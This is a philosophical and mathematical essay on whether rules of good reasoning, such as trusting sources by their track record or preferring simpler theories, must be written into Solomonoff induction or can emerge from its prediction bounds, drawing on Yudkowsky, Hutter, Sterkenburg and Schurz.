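# Must a good rule of epistemology be written into Solomonoff induction, or can it arise from prediction?

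## What Solomonoff induction is and what it could mean for it to contain a rule

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. Given a sequence of observations, it assigns a probability to each way the sequence might continue. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the observations come from, and initially gives shorter programs more weight. Programs lose weight when they predict badly, and the forecast is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff devised the theory in the early 1960s. No machine can carry it out in full. Computer scientists and philosophers study it as an ideal of how one would predict with unlimited computing power.

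Epistemology studies how to form beliefs well, and it offers rules for doing so, such as preferring the simpler of two theories that fit equally well or trusting the source with the better record. Most people who follow such rules never justify them. Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor, raised the hope of a single standard for judging them, by which a rule would be sound if the predictor contained it. Whether that hope is reasonable depends a good deal on what "contain" means, which depends on how the predictor works.

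### From observations to a forecast

Solomonoff induction takes its observations as one string of bits, in the order in which they arrived. Such a string can encode observations as detailed as video. *Solomonoff induction*, a dialogue by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the explanatory website Arbital, uses the example of a robot's webcam that produces sixty frames a second, each a number about 66 million bits long. A question about the world becomes a question about later bits. For example, Ashley, the dialogue's sceptical computer scientist, restates the question of whether Canada will invade the United States in a form that Blaine, its enthusiast, accepts. She asks how probable it is, given everything that has reached a person's senses since birth, that the next 300 million seconds (about nine and a half years) will include the sight of a headline announcing the invasion.

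Other tasks can also be framed as predicting the next entry in a sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) explain in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that one can classify objects by listing each known object followed by its class, then adding an object whose class is unknown and predicting the next entry.

A hypothesis is a program that reads the bits so far and returns a probability for the next one. The program "always 0" gives 0 a probability of 1 every time, and "fair coin" gives it one half. Another program, Laplace's rule of succession, fits in a line of code. After M ones and N zeros, it gives the next bit a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of being a one, so after a single 1 and four 0s it gives another 0 a probability of 5/7. This program learns, starting at one half and then following the observed frequencies. The hypotheses therefore include methods of reasoning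 as well as descriptions of worlds. Ashley objects that this confuses the map with the territory. Blaine answers that a way of predicting and a world in which it works well come as a pair. Whoever is right, a rule of epistemology can get into the predictor as one of these programs, without anyone having put it into the definition.

The universal machine is an idealised computer that can run any program, given the right code. The length of a program is the number of bits of code it takes on that machine. Before any observation, a program of length ℓ receives the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter describe 2^(−ℓ) as the chance of typing exactly that program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. Another machine would give programs different lengths and therefore different weights.

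The weights must not add up to more than 1, but Ashley points out that they easily could. If 0, 1 and 01 were all valid programs, their weights would be 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, which add up to 1.25. The usual remedy is to require that no valid program be the beginning of another, which keeps the sum over all programs at or below 1.

Learning happens by Bayesian updating. When a bit arrives, each program's weight gets multiplied by the probability which that program had given to the bit. A program that was sure of the bit keeps its weight, one that gave it a half loses half, and one that ruled it out drops to zero and never comes back. Write x for the string of bits so far, ℓ(p) for the length of program p, and p(x) for the product of the probabilities that p gave to the bits of x, one after another. The mixture is

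M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) · p(x), summed over all programs p,

and the forecast follows from it by comparing the two possible continuations, x with a 1 added and x with a 0 added:

probability that the next bit is 1 = M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

That is the whole definition. Programs can approach M(x) from below, but none can compute it exactly, partly because some programs run forever without giving an answer.

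Some expositions use only deterministic programs, which print a string without assigning probabilities. M(x) is then the chance that the universal machine prints something beginning with x when its code is chosen by random coin flips. Rathmanner and Hutter report that the two versions agree up to a constant factor. Roughly, this is because a program that models a fair coin gives each flip probability 1/2, so its contribution to M(x) halves with every flip, while a deterministic program needs one more bit of code for each flip, which also halves its weight. Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* starts from the random code and interprets it as the assumption that some program computed our history and we know nothing about that program. The extra weight for simple hypotheses follows from this assumption.

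### A toy case

Suppose we consider only three programs: "alternate 0 and 1", starting with 0, with weight 1/4; "always 0", with weight 1/4; and "fair coin", with weight 1/8. These weights correspond to programs two, two and three bits long, though real programs would be far longer. The calculation ignores all other programs, which share the remaining 3/8. The observations are 010101.

| Bits so far | Share of "alternate" | Share of "always 0" | Share of "fair coin" | Probability the mixture had given to the newest bit | Log loss (bits) |
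|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | – | – |
| 0 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 9/10 | 0.15 |
| 01 | 8/9 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 010 | 16/17 | 0 | 1/17 | 17/18 | 0.08 |
| 0101 | 32/33 | 0 | 1/33 | 33/34 | 0.04 |
| 01010 | 64/65 | 0 | 1/65 | 65/66 | 0.02 |
| 010101 | 128/129 | 0 | 1/129 | 129/130 | 0.01 |

The first 1 eliminates "always 0". Each bit halves the weight of "fair coin" and leaves the weight of "alternate" unchanged. After six bits, "fair coin" has weight 1/8 × 1/64 = 1/512 and "alternate" still has 1/4, a ratio of 1 to 128. The mixture weights the forecasts of both hypotheses accordingly, so the probability that the seventh bit is 0 is 128/129 + (1/129 × 1/2), or about 0.996.

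Including the omitted programs would change these figures. One of them alternates for six bits and then prints 1s forever. It fits the data exactly as well as "alternate" does, and it gets less weight only because its code is longer.

The last column of the table gives the log loss, the usual penalty for a forecast in this field, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A forecast of one half has a loss of one bit, and a forecast of certainty has no loss if it comes true. If the seventh bit turned out to be a 1, to which the mixture gives 1 chance in 258, the loss would be about 8 bits. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, shows that the losses sum to minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the entire string. Over the six bits, "alternate" loses nothing, "fair coin" loses 6 bits, and the mixture loses 1.31. The loss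 for "always 0" is infinite at the second bit.

Code length and log loss are both measured in bits, and a bit of one counts the same as a bit of the other. "Fair coin" has 3 bits of code and 6 bits of loss, for a total of 9. "Alternate" has 2 bits of code and no loss, for a total of 2. The difference is 7 bits, which gives the factor of 2^7 = 128 found above. A program that is one bit longer than another has to give the data twice the probability to match it.

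### How a rule can belong to the predictor

The definition of Solomonoff induction consists of a sum, a set of starting weights and a multiplication. It includes no explicit rule about trusting experts or avoiding wishful thinking, but familiar rules of reasoning like these might still be related to its parts in several ways.

| Standing of the rule | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Written in | It is part of the definition. | Forecast with every hypothesis that survives, not only with the best. |
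| Derived | It is not part of the definition, but one can prove it from there. | Do not expect to predict worse for having seen one more observation. |
| Learned | The data reward programs that follow it, and the mixture comes to match them. | Guess what other people will do by imagining oneself in their place. |
| Needed only by limited reasoners | It makes up for a shortage of time, memory or computing power. | Forget most of what the eye takes in. |
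| Missing | None of the above holds. | Perhaps: keep truths of logic apart from facts of experience. |

All five examples come from the dialogue, and the second and fourth are related. Ashley asks whether a mind might do better by forgetting more. Blaine agrees that a brain might, but not an ideal predictor. An ideal predictor could always forecast as if it had never seen the extra evidence, so it never expects looking at that evidence to make its forecasts worse.

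Unlike a derived rule, which holds whatever the observations are, a learned rule depends on what the world is like. For example, imagining oneself in another's place predicts well among creatures built like oneself. Observations of their behavior support the habit, but among very alien minds such observations would count against it. The mixture also acquires only forecasts from a successful program. If one program follows the rule and another makes the same forecasts in a different way, observations can never distinguish them, and only their code lengths determine which carries more weight. So "the mixture has learned the rule" can mean only that it predicts as a follower of the rule would.

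Solomonoff induction promotes a rule if the rule is derived or learned without being written in. The term comes from Ashley, who uses it to argue against the last of seventeen pieces of advice that Blaine draws from the theory, which is that one's epistemology should have no rules beyond those needed for Solomonoff induction "or something like it". Blaine wants to exclude rules that forbid science to examine some part of reality. Ashley calls items like this one completeness clauses and distrusts them. She grants that perhaps a good rule should be one that Solomonoff induction promotes, in the sense that it arises from simple ways of reasoning that predict well. But it does not follow that a rule must be explicitly in the formalism or be thrown out.

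Blaine would like to think it is enough that the formula raises the weight of good reasoners. When Ashley worries that people reason in modular explanations, with parts they can reuse, rather than in one long block of code, he replies that the mixture already includes a copy of her thinking that. Ashley answers that natural selection produced intelligent humans, yet population genetics does not explain how intelligence works, because the intelligence is in the humans and not in the process that selected them. In the same way, a formula that gives good reasoners more weight need not itself be an account of good reasoning. Blaine concedes that Solomonoff induction may be something that "bootstraps to good epistemology" and not the whole of it, but he maintains that the formula already contains a good deal of epistemology.

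This leaves more than one test for whether Solomonoff induction contains a rule. On the strict test, the rule must be written into it or follow from something that is. On a looser test, the rule may also be learned. Rules for limited reasoners pass neither test. Someone who wants a standard for ideal minds can ignore them, but someone who wants advice for people still needs them.

### Two claims of completeness

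People who call Solomonoff induction complete may mean either of two things.

The first claim is that no method predicts better than the mixture. The defensible version is that, against any given computable method of prediction, the mixture's total extra log loss stays below a fixed number of bits, however long the sequence runs. Taken literally, the claim is false, since "alternate" scored perfectly in the toy case while the mixture lost 1.31 bits. The defensible version is a mathematical claim, and the disputes about its worth concern how large the fixed number may be and whether something that no program can compute should count as a method at all.

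The second claim is that nothing else belongs to good reasoning. This is a thesis about epistemology, so a theorem about log loss can't establish it alone. It follows from the first claim only with a further premise, roughly that the point of reasoning about the world is to predict observations. Rathmanner and Hutter defend something close to this premise. They argue that every relevant problem of induction can be framed as sequence prediction, and that only the predictions matter for making effective decisions, even if people find the models behind them satisfying. If we accept the premise, it is hard to explain how Solomonoff induction could be missing a rule. People who value understanding for its own sake, or who think some beliefs are true or false even though this makes no difference to observation, will reject the second claim but may still accept the first.

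### From Solomonoff to Hutter and Yudkowsky

Solomonoff's early claims were modest and concerned prediction. He first presented his results at a Caltech conference in 1960, according to History of Information's *Solomonoff Begins Algorithmic Information Theory*, and published them in two parts in March and June 1964. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff 1964) proposed four models of prediction, one of them equivalent to a Bayesian scheme with prior probabilities based on the lengths of inputs to a universal machine. Solomonoff was not certain that the first model was equivalent to the other three. He offered few rigorous results, and compared the accuracy of his models' predictions with that of other methods. Leonid Levin gave the theory its exact form around 1970, and in 1978 Solomonoff published a proof that the forecasts converge to the true probabilities whenever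 a computable process generates the data. By 1997 he was recommending the theory as a "gold standard" for induction systems, even though it is incomputable.

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, combined Solomonoff's predictor with a rule for choosing actions to define AIXI, an idealised agent that he described in a 2005 book. In 2007 he argued that Solomonoff induction essentially solves the problem of induction, the question of what entitles anyone to draw conclusions about the unobserved from the observed. Rathmanner and Hutter repeat this verdict and say that Solomonoff induction is to induction as classical logic is to deduction. Their table comparing the two gives deduction a separate column, with its own axioms and rule of inference, so theirs is a theory of all inductive reasoning but not obviously of all reasoning. They add that no theory is perfect, and they admit that other methods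 may do better on short sequences and specific problems.

Yudkowsky's dialogue extends the claim of completeness from induction to epistemology as a whole. Blaine asks how one would do epistemology with unlimited computing power, and offers Solomonoff's formula as the answer. He compares the problem to chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in an 1830s essay that no machine could play the game. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a procedure that would play it perfectly on a large enough computer, and in 1997 a machine beat the world champion. On this view, knowing the solution for unlimited computing power means at least knowing what the problem is. But Ashley makes many of the best points in the dialogue, and her objections are still open when it ends, so the broader claim shouldn't be attributed to Yudkowsky without qualification.

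When the forum LessWrong republished the text in March 2021 as Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, readers objected to the chess comparison. A commenter, gjm, pointed out that perfect chess needs only a very large finite computation, whereas Solomonoff's formula needs an infinite one, and that Shannon had also described a weaker player that could be built. The commenter suggested keeping the idea as a heuristic: when two explanations of the same observations can both be written as programs, and nothing else separates them, we should prefer the one whose shortest program is shorter. Lang similarly regards the theory as a useful model but probably not a theory of everything.

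The remaining critics attack two different claims. Sterkenburg, a philosopher of science, doubts that even the claim about prediction delivers much. He thinks the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks in passing, "did we need all this math for that?" Other critics don't dispute the forecasts but object that Solomonoff induction leaves out most of science. Scientists invent concepts before they have anything to test, as Faraday did when he looked at iron filings around a magnet and began to talk of lines. They also make new things to study; Kirchhoff's laws would have been of little use before there were electric circuits. And they build theories in order to make something work. Some defenders accept all of this, but say that Solomonoff induction is a forecaster, so it is no criticism that it doesn't run experiments. That reply keeps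 the claim about prediction but gives up the claim that Solomonoff induction covers the rest of science.

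## Trusting sources by their record

A good general rule is to trust a source in proportion to how often it has been right. This rule is the clearest candidate for one that is learned through prediction, because nothing in the definition of Solomonoff induction concerns sources. Suppose a patient's two doctors disagree. The predictor receives their opinions as bits, just as it would receive a thermometer reading. If its forecasts come to depend more on the doctor who has been right more often, that is because programs that use her opinions predicted the observations better.

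The definition of Solomonoff induction does apply a similar rule to programs. In *Universal Prediction* (2018), Sterkenburg finds this idea in Solomonoff's 1964 paper, whose last model takes a weighted mean over all possible methods of evaluating probabilities. But the doctor is part of what the programs have to predict, not one of the methods being weighted. Her record can affect the mixture's predictions only if some program tracks it, and that program starts with very little weight. How much worse does the mixture predict because of this low starting weight?

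### The bound on extra loss

Take any program p with starting weight w, and any string of observations x. The mixture gives x the probability

M(x) = w · p(x) + the corresponding terms for all other programs.

None of the other terms is negative, so leaving them out can only lower the sum:

M(x) ≥ w · p(x).

Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives total log losses and turns the inequality around:

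total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of p + (−log₂ w).

A program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), so −log₂ w is simply ℓ. The mixture therefore never falls more than ℓ bits behind the program, however long the string becomes. (Some programs stop producing output, so M(x0) and M(x1) may add up to less than M(x). The forecast divides by their sum, which can only raise the probability of what happened, so the bound still holds.)

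The toy case in the previous section shows how tight the bound can be. "Alternate" started with a share of 2/5 among the three programs, so the mixture could lose at most −log₂(2/5), or 1.32 bits, more than "alternate" did. It lost 1.31 bits more.

The proof covers every string, including one chosen by an opponent to make the predictor perform badly. It does not assume that a program generated the data, or that the data are typical of anything. The bound does not grow with the number of observations, so the extra loss per observation shrinks towards zero. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) sets out this step for the case where a known process generates the data.

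### Two weather services

Suppose two weather services announce every morning whether it will rain that day. Service A is right 90% of the time and service B 50% of the time. It rains on half of all days, and the only pattern is that A's reports tend to match the weather. Each day adds three bits to the observations: A's report, B's report and the weather.

One program gives rain a probability of one half every day. Another, the record-keeper, counts how often each service has been right and takes the better service's success rate as the probability that its report is correct. Its code is 200 bits longer. Both programs predict the services' reports identically, so their predictions differ only on the weather.

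Guessing takes 1 bit a day. Once its counts have settled, the record-keeper gives a probability of 0.9 to whatever A reported. This takes −log₂ 0.9, or 0.152 bits, when A is right and −log₂ 0.1, or 3.322 bits, when A is wrong. The average is (0.9 × 0.152) + (0.1 × 3.322) = 0.469 bits a day, which is 0.531 fewer than guessing. At that rate, the record-keeper makes up for its 200 extra bits of code after about 377 days. Learning A's success rate from scratch, by Laplace's rule, adds just under 5 bits, or about nine more days. Twenty days after the two programs reach equal weight, the record-keeper typically has about 1,600 times the weight of the guesser.

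The wait depends heavily on how good the source is.

| How often the source is right | Loss per day from following it (bits) | Saving over guessing (bits) | Days to repay 200 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.919 | 218 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 | 377 |
| 75% | 0.811 | 0.189 | 1,060 |
| 60% | 0.971 | 0.029 | about 6,900 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | never |

A source that is right only 10% of the time is just as useful for prediction as one that is right 90% of the time, because a program can predict the opposite of what the first reports. The rule as people usually word it would have us nearly ignore the first source. When that rule conflicts with good prediction, the mixture follows good prediction.

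With only one good source, the data may never favor the general rule, because a program that trusts A at 90% without keeping records makes nearly the same forecasts and probably has shorter code. The mixture then learns a fact about A instead of the rule. The data favor the rule once there are enough sources. Suppose each source reports on a different question, a program that lists the sources needs 20 bits of code to specify each one and its accuracy, and the record-keeper loses 5 bits per source in learning that accuracy from the data. The record-keeper's total is then 200 bits plus 5 per source, against 20 per source for the list, so its total is lower from the fourteenth source on. People meet far more than fourteen sources in a lifetime, so I think it is fair to call the rule learned in a world like ours.

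### Why useful rules need no place in the definition

The proof applies beyond weather services to any rule precise enough for a program to follow. Some program makes forecasts by following the rule, and that program has a finite length ℓ. On any sequence, the mixture loses at most ℓ bits more than this program. So if following the rule saves more and more bits over time, the mixture gets all but at most ℓ bits of that saving, even though nobody wrote the rule into it. Adding the rule to the definition could reduce the total loss by at most ℓ bits.

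This is the best argument for Ashley's view that Solomonoff induction may promote a good rule without containing it. The argument is strong, but it covers less than it may seem to.

This applies only to rules that improve prediction. The mixture gives no credit to a rule that we should hear both sides of a quarrel before judging it, even when the second side never changes our forecast. Even the rule about track records might not improve prediction, because a good record need not continue. A source might predict well until people rely on it and badly from then on. In a world full of such sources, the mixture would correctly learn to discount good records.

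The constant can also be so large that the bound is useless. Over 10,000 yes-or-no questions, pure guessing loses 10,000 bits. If the shortest program that follows some rule is a million bits long, the bound allows the mixture to do far worse than guessing. The mixture avoids this only because the program that guesses is short, so the mixture can't do much worse than that program. A realistic record-keeper may well be a million bits long, because it has to pick out a doctor's voice from raw sensory data, work out what she is claiming, and recognise later whether the claim came true. The figure of 200 bits makes sense only for a program that can already do these things. Recognising voices and understanding speech also help to predict many things besides doctors, and those better predictions make up for most of the added length. But nobody knows how many bits are left over, and the number also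 depends on the universal machine. Sterkenburg points out that, for one particular sequence, switching machines can change the length of the shortest description by any amount.

Whether the total shortfall has a fixed bound also depends on how we score forecasts. Such a bound exists for log loss, and a suitably adapted method achieves one for squared error. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, says that if we score by the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the best general guarantee allows the total shortfall to grow with the square root of the number of rounds, though the shortfall per round still goes to zero. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, obtained related results for many kinds of loss, but they concern expected loss when the data come from a process in the mixture, which is a weaker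 guarantee than one for every sequence.

### Matching a rule and holding it

Suppose that after we have followed A for three years, a third service, C, begins to report. A ledger from another town shows that C was right on 95 of its last 100 days there. Someone who holds the rule will trust C on the first morning. The mixture's forecast that morning depends on how its weight is spread over programs that have all matched the rule perfectly so far. One program keeps a record for every source, another has instructions only for A, and a third follows A until a new service appears and then guesses.

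The bound limits the total error from such surprises but not the error on any given day, so a perfect match so far does not guarantee a match tomorrow. A person who holds a rule has already decided what to do in cases that have not come up.

People who hold a rule can also give it as their reason for a belief. A patient can explain that she believes one doctor because of his record, notice that she has been ignoring another doctor's record, and change her policy if a friend shows her that the first doctor only takes easy cases. The mixture gives only a probability, without reasons. That is enough if the point of reasoning is to predict observations, but I doubt that most people who teach the rule to their children see it that way, because they want the child to be able to explain why they trust a source.

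### Schurz's meta-induction

Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher at Düsseldorf, explicitly proposes weighting prediction methods by their track record, which he calls meta-induction. He wants to solve the problem of induction and starts from an idea of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Reichenbach conceded that no one can prove that induction will succeed, but hoped to show that it succeeds if any method does. This argument fails for the kind of induction he had in mind, which is about events, such as projecting the observed frequency of rain, because a clairvoyant might foresee a sequence that has no stable frequency. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) applies induction to the methods instead. If a clairvoyant predicts better, the meta-inductivist will notice and follow the clairvoyant.

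Schurz restricts the claim to accessible methods, meaning those whose forecasts and past results the reasoner can observe. These methods can work in any way, so they may be algorithms, experts or oracles.

The obvious policy, always copying the method with the best record so far, is unsafe because a method can predict well until it takes the lead and badly as soon as the forecaster copies it. Schurz (2020), in *Meta-Induction*, compares this to a stock market bubble. No other all-or-nothing policy works in every case either. Sterkenburg gives a simple example in which the two candidates are "always 0" and "always 1". If the forecaster has to choose 0 or 1 each time, an opponent can make every forecast wrong, although one of the candidates must be right at least half the time. The remedy is to forecast a weighted average of the candidates' predictions.

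The choice of weights is a problem for the rule this section began with. Schurz shows that weights directly proportional to success rates are not optimal, because inferior sources never drop out. With our two weather services the weights would be in the ratio of 90 to 50, so B would always keep more than a third of the weight. If we score each forecast as 1 minus its distance from the outcome, A averages 0.9, while the proportional mixture averages (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5)/1.4, or about 0.757, however much data we collect.

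Schurz recommends weights that grow exponentially with success. With m candidates after n rounds, a candidate with total score S gets the weight e^(ηS), where η = √(8 ln m/(n + 1)). The average score then stays within 1.77 × √(ln m/n) of the best candidate's, on every sequence. For two candidates and 1,000 rounds, this bound is 0.047, whereas proportional trust leaves a permanent gap of 0.143. So "in proportion to how often it has been right" is good advice only if "in proportion" is read loosely. A source that keeps doing worse than the alternatives should end up with almost no influence.

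Schurz reports a test of meta-induction on an Australian football tipping competition in which 1,071 people forecast 1,514 matches from 2005 to 2012. In six of the eight seasons a different person came first, so nobody could have picked the winner in advance, yet meta-induction was always at the top. After 100 rounds, the theoretical limit on its shortfall from the best player was 0.13, and the actual shortfall was 0.026.

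Sterkenburg shows that, under log loss, exponential weighting with η = 1 (and natural logarithms) is exactly Bayesian updating from equal starting weights. Solomonoff's mixture is therefore a meta-inductivist whose candidates are all the programs. Schurz's candidates are few and include real people, whereas a person gets into Solomonoff's mixture only through programs that model her or use what she says. Schurz counts Solomonoff's preference for short programs as one biased prior among others, and wants a justification that needs no particular prior.

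### What stating the rule gains

Stating the rule outright saves time. If two weather services announce probabilities and we start with equal trust in each, the proof above shows that our extra loss is at most −log₂(1/2), or 1 bit. For 1,071 tipsters, the limit is about 10 bits. The record-keeping program started 200 bits behind and needed more than a year of daily forecasts to catch up. A patient who will see a dozen doctors in her life would never learn the rule that way, so she would have it only if it were stated at the start.

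The comparison slightly favors the explicit rule, because someone has already told the meta-inductivist which parts of the world are sources and which of their claims came true. Schurz's result also guarantees only that the meta-inductivist will do about as well as the best candidate. Suppose both services were right 90% of the time and made their mistakes independently. A program that combined their reports would be almost 99% sure when they agreed and undecided when they didn't. Its average loss would be 0.258 bits a day, compared with 0.469 for following either service alone. The mixture contains such programs, but a meta-inductivist can count on that improvement only if someone adds the combined method to the candidates.

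The supply of candidate methods is a weak point of meta-induction generally. Schurz says that it cannot succeed without competent methods to choose from. He mentions a 2010 computer tournament in which players who learned from others beat those who learned alone, but did worse when they had only one another to learn from. New candidates are a further difficulty because they have no record. Sterkenburg argued in a 2019 paper that the theory must be able to handle a growing pool of strategies. In response, Schurz credits each newcomer with the meta-inductivist's own past success, which preserves the guarantee as long as the number of candidates grows more slowly than exponentially. Solomonoff's mixture avoids the problem by including every program from the start, but this makes it incomputable.

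The explicit rule also has a defence that people can examine and dispute. Feldbacher-Escamilla (2019, in *Epistemic Engineering*) applies the approach to testimony and to disagreement between equally qualified people, and holds that a method can be justified by doing best among the available alternatives. The approach also applies to unusual sources. When a critic, Pitts, argued that believers in prophecy also rely on its past success, Schurz agreed that nothing rules prophecy out in advance, but objected that its record rests on hearsay.

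Philosophers still disagree about how much this defence justifies. Sterkenburg concluded that Schurz's argument comes "remarkably close" to justifying induction, but that it justifies following the inductive method only for now, while its record is the best. This is similar to the difference between matching a rule and holding it, since one can take a source's advice today without endorsing how it reasons. In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, Schurz (2024) replied with a version meant to support general conclusions as well. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* grants for the sake of argument that meta-induction is optimal, but disputes the step from there to ordinary induction about events.

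One can add the rule to Solomonoff induction by giving the record-keeping program half of the starting weight and the original mixture the other half. By the same proof, the new mixture never falls more than 1 bit behind either of them. If a thousand favored rules shared the weight equally with the original mixture, the limit would be about 10 bits. Choosing a universal machine on which the favored programs are short would have much the same effect, and Sterkenburg notes that Solomonoff came to accept the choice of machine as a way to include prior information.

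Blaine is right to advise against extra rules that forbid hypotheses, which are the kind he wanted to keep out. If such a rule gives zero weight to every program that breaks it, and one of those programs predicts better than all the rest, no amount of evidence will give that program any weight, and the loss may grow without limit. An extra rule that is only a favored hypothesis does little harm even when it is bad, because evidence can outweigh it.

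## Preferring simpler theories

Solomonoff induction favors hypotheses with short programs from the start. This is why Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, is the rule people most often call part of the definition. Solomonoff made the link himself in 1964, when he took the simplest hypothesis to be the one with the shortest description. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) still says that weighting by length "embodies" the razor.

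Simple theories are easier to remember and calculate with, and we can prefer them for that reason without a theorem. The claim that they are also more likely to lead us to the truth is disputed. Defending it requires a way to measure simplicity and a reason why simplicity, measured that way, should go with truth, and Solomonoff induction seems to supply both.

### The argument from reliability

Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, reconstructs an argument that many writings on the subject suggest without spelling out:

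1. Solomonoff's predictors have a distinctive preference for simplicity.
2. Solomonoff's predictors are reliable.
3. Therefore, predictors that prefer simplicity are reliable.

Step 1 identifies simplicity with compressibility. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million alternating bits, but printing the results of a million coin flips almost certainly takes a program about as long as the list of results. Roughly, the predictor gives more probability to the next bit that leaves the whole string more compressible. The standard textbook, by Li and Vitányi, calls this definition of simplicity "objective and absolute."

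Step 2 is Solomonoff's 1978 convergence theorem. Suppose that a program can at least approximate the probabilities of the process generating the data, and that this process has weight w. Then the predictor's expected extra log loss, summed over infinitely many forecasts, is at most −log₂ w. Because this total is finite, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities. Defenders consider the condition on the process mild, so they say that the predictor is reliable in essentially every case.

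Sterkenburg's reply is that step 2 owes nothing to step 1. He shows this by describing exactly the same predictors without mentioning length.

### The same predictors without program lengths

Recall the version of Solomonoff induction in which coin flips write the code for a universal machine U. The probability of a string x is then

M_U(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(c)), summed over the shortest codes c that make U print x,

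where "shortest" means that no beginning of c would already do the job, and U may go on to print more after x. Each choice of U gives a different predictor.

Now forget about code. List all the hypotheses whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and call them ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on. Give each a positive weight, by any computable rule you like, so that the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture is

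ξ_w(x) = Σ wᵢ · νᵢ(x), summed over all hypotheses i.

Each choice of weights gives a different predictor. The representation theorem, which Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved, equates the two collections:

{M_U : U is a universal machine} = {ξ_w : w is an allowed weighting}.

(The theorem leaves out the probability of the empty string, which doesn't matter here.)

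A universal machine first reads a code word that specifies which machine to imitate, then treats the remaining bits as that machine's input. In one half of the proof, we group the codes by this first word, and M_U becomes a mixture in which each hypothesis has the weight 2^(−length of its code word).

The other half constructs a machine to match weights we choose. Suppose we want an elaborate hypothesis to have weight 3/8. Since 3/8 = 1/4 + 1/8, we give it one code word of two bits and another of three bits, and coin flips will produce one or the other with probability 3/8. Doing the same for every hypothesis yields a universal machine that reproduces the chosen weights exactly. The elaborate hypothesis has a very short program on this machine because we chose to give it a large weight.

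In *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015), Sterkenburg extends the result to the choice of coin. Suppose each bit of the code is chosen by a coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten. The code 1111 then has probability 0.66 and the code 0 has probability 0.1, so a code four times as long can have more than six times the weight. As U varies, this coin generates the same collection of predictors as a fair one, apart from a minor condition on the machines. So does any other computable source of random bits that gives no single infinite string a positive probability. The link between short code and high weight therefore comes from using a fair coin, which the definition does not require.

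This also weakens a defence of Occam's razor that starts from ignorance. Solomonoff suggested that we treat all codes of the same length as equally probable, since we have no reason to prefer one to another. The preference for simplicity then follows, but treating the codes as equally probable amounts to choosing the fair coin.

The same predictor can come from different weightings of the hypotheses. Suppose hypothesis C always gives a string the average of the probabilities that A and B give it. Weights of 1/2 for A and 1/2 for B then produce the same forecasts as weights of 1/4 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/2 for C. In *Universal Learning Theory* (2011), Hutter's proposal gives each hypothesis the weight 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. Hutter had argued that these weights are the best possible because, up to a constant factor, no other allowed weighting gives any hypothesis more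 weight. Sterkenburg proves that one can rewrite every mixture in the collection with weights that have this property, so the property can't single out a best mixture.

### What makes the predictors reliable

Sterkenburg uses the theorem to restate the argument. Step 1 is now that the predictors give some weight to every hypothesis that a program can approximate, and step 2 is that they are reliable if one of those hypotheses is true. "We got out what we put in, after all," he writes, since the conclusion is that predictors that make a certain assumption do well when it holds.

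Convergence also holds for any countable list of hypotheses with positive weights. If we list the hypotheses in an arbitrary computable order and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the resulting predictor converges as surely as one that started from program lengths. Wood and colleagues show that a predictor need not even be a mixture to converge. It only needs universal dominance, which means that, for each hypothesis, it gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. The class of predictors with this property is strictly larger than Solomonoff's, and Wood and colleagues end by asking whether the extra properties of Solomonoff's predictors have any benefit for induction.

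In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg repeats the point with machine learning in mind. He says the theory's lesson about good prediction is universal dominance, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds.

The obvious reason to prefer simpler theories is faster learning. A predictor's extra loss is at most −log₂ w, where w is the starting weight of the true hypothesis, so it learns quickly when w is large. A predictor that favors short programs therefore learns quickly in a world that a short program describes, and more slowly in other worlds.

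That is a good reason to favor short programs if we already think we live in such a world, which the theorem does not show. Physics gives some evidence that we do, since its known laws would fit into a fairly small program. But this defends the razor by its past success, and a participant in the forum thread *New Philosophical Work on Solomonoff Induction* asked whether that argument itself relies on induction.

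### Must complicated theories get less weight?

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Blaine offers a different argument, which doesn't depend on reliability. There are infinitely many programs, and their weights can add up to at most 1. If every program gets some weight, at most 99 can have 1% or more, and every program more complex than the most complex of these has less than 1%. The same reasoning works for any other threshold, such as a millionth of a percent. So in the limit, complex hypotheses must be less probable than simple ones as a matter of logic.

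Ashley likes the argument but notices that it never uses program length. Blaine had allowed any definition of simplicity that puts only finitely many programs at each level of simplicity. Counting the gods that a theory mentions would not qualify, because infinitely many theories mention none. Counting the letters in a theory's English statement would qualify, and by that measure "God did it" is much simpler than Maxwell's equations. The argument supports letter count and program length equally, although the two disagree about nearly every case where someone might want to use Occam's razor.

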